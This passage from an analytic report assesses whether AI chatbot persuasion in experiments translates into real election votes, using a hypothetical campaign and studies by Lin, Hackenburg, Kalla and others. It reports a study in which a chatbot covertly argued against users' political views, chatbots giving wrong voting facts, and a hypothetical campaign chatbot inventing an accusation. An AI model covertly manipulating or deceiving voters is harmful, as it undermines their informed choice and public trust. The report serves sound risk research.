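Checking each group separately takes a larger human sample. Shao and colleagues calculate that a match to within 0.2 standard deviations requires more than about 136 people in each arm of the experiment, however many artificial voters there are. If undecided voters make up a fifth of the electorate, researchers would need 680 people per arm to include 136 of them, or 1,360 people across two arms. They could instead recruit extra undecided voters and give them less weight in the overall average.

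## Carrying results over to real elections

Even if a chatbot from Adler's campaign persuades real people in an experiment, and artificial voters respond to it in the same way, it could make almost no difference to an election. Nearly everyone assigned to a message in an experiment receives it, whereas a campaign has to find voters who will listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, but estimating the effect on votes takes several more steps.

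### From a conversation to a vote

In an example with invented figures, a town has 100,000 registered voters and turnout is 60%. Adler's campaign texts 40,000 of Brandt's supporters, inviting them to chat with an AI system about the election. In an earlier experiment, one in ten of Brandt's supporters switched to Adler after such a chat.

| Step | Share who get through | Voters left |
|---|---|---|
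| Receive the text | | 40,000 |
| Read it and have a conversation | 5% | 2,000 |
| Switch to Adler | 10% | 200 |
| Have not drifted back by election day | 40% | 80 |
| Are not won back by Brandt's campaign | 75% | 60 |
| Vote | 60% | 36 |

The experiment showed an effect of 10 percentage points per conversation, but in the election Adler gains 36 of the 60,000 votes, or 0.06 points. Brandt loses the same number, so the gap between them changes by 0.12 points.

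Making the chatbot more persuasive would help Adler less than getting more people to talk to it. Adler would gain 360 votes if the chatbot converted everybody it talked to, but 720 if all 40,000 people talked to it and it was only as persuasive as it is now.

Each percentage has to describe the people who completed the previous step. The 10% comes from paid participants, but the few voters who answer a campaign's text may be easier to persuade because they are undecided, or harder because they only want to argue. The table also leaves out voters who then persuade their friends. In the Facebook turnout experiment, friends accounted for most of the extra votes.

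### How far AI moves people who take part

The best-known test with real candidates is Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Nature, 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects were larger before Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election in 2025.

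A shift of 3.9 points on that scale is not the same as 3.9% of the vote, because someone whose preference for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 still votes for Trump. One of the journal's referees asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint. According to the newsletter *When AI Persuades*, about 1 in 25 participants in the United States and 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland said they would change their vote. These are stated intentions, and another referee pointed out that the researchers had not measured real behaviour and that people who agree to chat with an AI system may be unusually open to new arguments.

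According to that referee's summary of the American results, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. The newsletter reports half, but the referee was working from the manuscript.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set a tougher test by having AI systems and human persuaders argue for the same ten British policy positions. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

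All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
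| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The coached debaters lost to the AI even though they had practised against it and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

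AI can also change what people do. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports a 19.7 percentage point rise in petition signing and no correlation between the effects on attitudes and on behaviour, so a message that changes more minds won't necessarily produce more signatures.

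Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared each month, only 1% would be left after five months. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, about 14% of the AI's effect lasted at least that long. Persuasion therefore probably fades quickly at first and then more slowly, although the two studies used different models. A conversation in the last week of a campaign should be worth several held in the spring.

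### Eight weeks with a chatbot that takes sides

All of these participants knew they had signed up for a conversation, and most of the chatbots argued openly. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when persuasion has to wait for an opening. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
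- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. With a hypothetical standard deviation of 25 points on a 0–100 scale, the effects would be about 1 point and 9 points.

Kalla also expresses these effects as changes of 1 and 21 percentage points in answers to a yes-or-no question about the policy. These figures count people who switch sides, so they depend on how many started near the dividing line. If attitudes followed a bell curve and everyone moved by 0.36 standard deviations, at most about 14% of people would cross any one line. For the change to reach 21 points, many participants must have started close to the line, some must have moved much further than others, or the yes-or-no question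 must have been more sensitive than the full attitude measure.

The covert chatbot's effect is fairly certain to be small. With equal groups of about 1,050 people, the margin of error would be around ±0.09 standard deviations, even without adjusting for people's earlier answers. The true effect could be zero or about 0.1, but not close to 0.36.

Kalla infers that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This seems right for a campaign that has to start the conversation itself. It is harder to tell whether covert argument is weak in itself, because the result averages over everyone who had the chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If the policy came up for one user in ten and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the average effect on those who discussed it would be 0.034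 ÷ 0.1 = 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. If everyone discussed it, covert argument was about ten times weaker than the open conversation.

The difference matters because elections come up more often than most economic policies. In October 2026, NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* described voters using AI to research their ballots and even to choose candidates. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found chatbots getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Voters who consult chatbots raise the subject themselves and want an answer, unlike people who receive an unwanted text. But they haven't agreed to an argument with a declared advocate either, so none of Kalla's three groups quite represents them.

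The open conversation may also have benefited from its timing. It came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade than that of an argument made in the first week.

Adler couldn't run the covert campaign anyway, because only a company that controls a chatbot can change how it answers everyone. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a real effect of 1 percentage point carried over into the votes of everyone who used a popular chatbot, it would be far larger than the 0.06 points Adler gained by text. A campaign can still try to influence the chatbot's sources. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, an organisation that recruits liberal candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what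 chatbots say about them. His team has built a system for this, which may bias his view.

### What the midterms can show

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's success in experiments has not turned into influence. His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. Polls in key races also underestimated Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing from AI advertising should have helped Republicans.

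This is decent evidence against a large late swing, but it can't rule out a small one. If AI advertising gained Republicans half a point, Democrats would have beaten their polls by 4.5 points without it instead of 4, and nobody could tell the difference. The comparison also misses anyone persuaded before the last polls, because those polls already reflected their views. AI-generated advertisements may cost less to make than other advertisements, but viewers still can't argue with them, so we can infer little from their failure about how well AI persuades people in conversation.

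The text messages are more informative. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted voters answered the chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At that reply rate, Adler's 40,000 texts would start 680 conversations instead of 2,000, and the gain would fall from 36 votes to 12. These figures come from only one campaign, though, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns are experimenting with AI texts mainly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them.

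Foreign influence operations seem to fail even earlier, at finding an audience. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts, and some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Tadepalli calls the operations hilariously ineffective, but their failure to find an audience leaves open how their messages would have affected people who saw them. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) similarly warns that reports of AI misuse show that people are trying to exert influence but not how well it works.

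No published study appears to have randomly assigned midterm voters to an AI campaign and then checked the official vote. Even such a study might not settle whether simulated results carry over to real elections. The door-to-door experiment in Cava de' Tirreni had a standard error of more than a point after adjustment, about 18 times Adler's gain of 0.06 points. Effects of the size shown in the table would be undetectable in almost any election.

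### Could AI still decide an election?

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees with Tadepalli that persuading people is the easy part. Getting their attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Yet campaigns have a reason to try, because he cites an estimate from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those rates, $1 million would persuade 13,000 to 21,000 voters instead of 10,000, if that many would talk to a chatbot. The saving is real but not revolutionary, and a rival with the same tools could cancel much of its benefit.

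People who worry about AI persuasion often point out that some elections are extremely close. Suppose Adler is 300 votes behind out of 60,000 and needs just over 150 people to switch and vote. At the table's rate of 18 such votes per 1,000 conversations, the campaign would need about 8,400 conversations. For that, 21% of the texted voters would have to reply, over twelve times the rate in the midterm campaign. The conversations could close a gap of 20 votes, but a better leaflet could also do that.

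Networks of bots could get around the low reply rate by posting where people are already reading. Their posts would be less persuasive than conversations, since *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found a conversation 41 to 52% more persuasive than a static AI-written message. The bots might also still miss many people. In IO Factory, operators ran about one account in eleven, but only half the civilians had a recorded interaction with an operator account. Real operators would also have to avoid having their accounts removed.

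Models are improving as well. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, so a campaign's choice of model already matters. The table suggests that the gains from better models would soon run out if all they did was win more arguments.

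But a better model might also improve the other steps. It could write a first message that more people answer, notice which voters are wavering, or give people a reason to come back next week, before the effect of the last conversation has faded. The sceptics' case is weakest here, because it treats attention as separate from a model's ability, although getting attention is also a skill. The students in Capture the Narrative learned within four weeks how to push their posts to the top of a trending page. Nobody has shown that an AI campaign can do the equivalent with real voters, and judging by the midterms, it wasn't happening on a large scale in 2026. The sceptics are probably right about messages that campaigns push at voters today, but there is much less evidence about chatbots that voters consult by choice.

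### Which testbed results carry over

A vote swing from a testbed doesn't carry over to a real election. The 1.78-point swing in Capture the Narrative, for instance, comes from a platform where bots wrote most of the posts. Adding real-world figures for the missing steps still leaves a very uncertain estimate, because the errors multiply. If the reply rate, the share persuaded and the share who stay persuaded could each be half or double the values in the table, Adler's gain could range from about 5 to 288 votes.

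A comparison between two messages can still be valid when nobody knows those figures. Suppose Adler tests two versions of the chatbot, and one persuades twice as many people. If both use the same opening text and their effects fade at the same rate, the more persuasive version should win about twice as many votes, whether 1% of voters reply or 20%.

The comparison fails when the messages reach different numbers of people. Suppose an advertisement persuades 10 of every 1,000 people who see it, and a conversation persuades 15. In a testbed that gives everyone one or the other, the conversation clearly persuades more people. In the town, 20,000 people see the advertisement and 2,000 have the conversation, so the advertisement persuades 200 people and the conversation 30. Researchers should therefore compare formats by the number of people persuaded per voter contacted, or per dollar. If the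 campaign wants supporters to turn out, researchers also need to measure an action, because changes in attitude and behaviour can be unrelated.

Findings about how persuasion works are more likely to carry over, provided the real channel has the same features as the testbed. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short, slow messages. Even without a forecast of votes, that result gives a campaign that sends two-sentence texts reason not to expect the full advantage the AI had in the experiment.

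Reputational damage and backlash need their own estimates because they can reach voters who never talk to a chatbot. The clinic accusation is short enough for a headline, and news that Adler's chatbot invented it could also reach many more people than the chatbot did. If 10,000 of Adler's voters hear the story and 1% of them stay at home, Adler loses 100 votes, nearly three times the 36 that the chatbot gained. To detect this, a testbed needs a news outlet that can report on the campaigns' methods, and voters who can read its reports without having talked to the chatbot.
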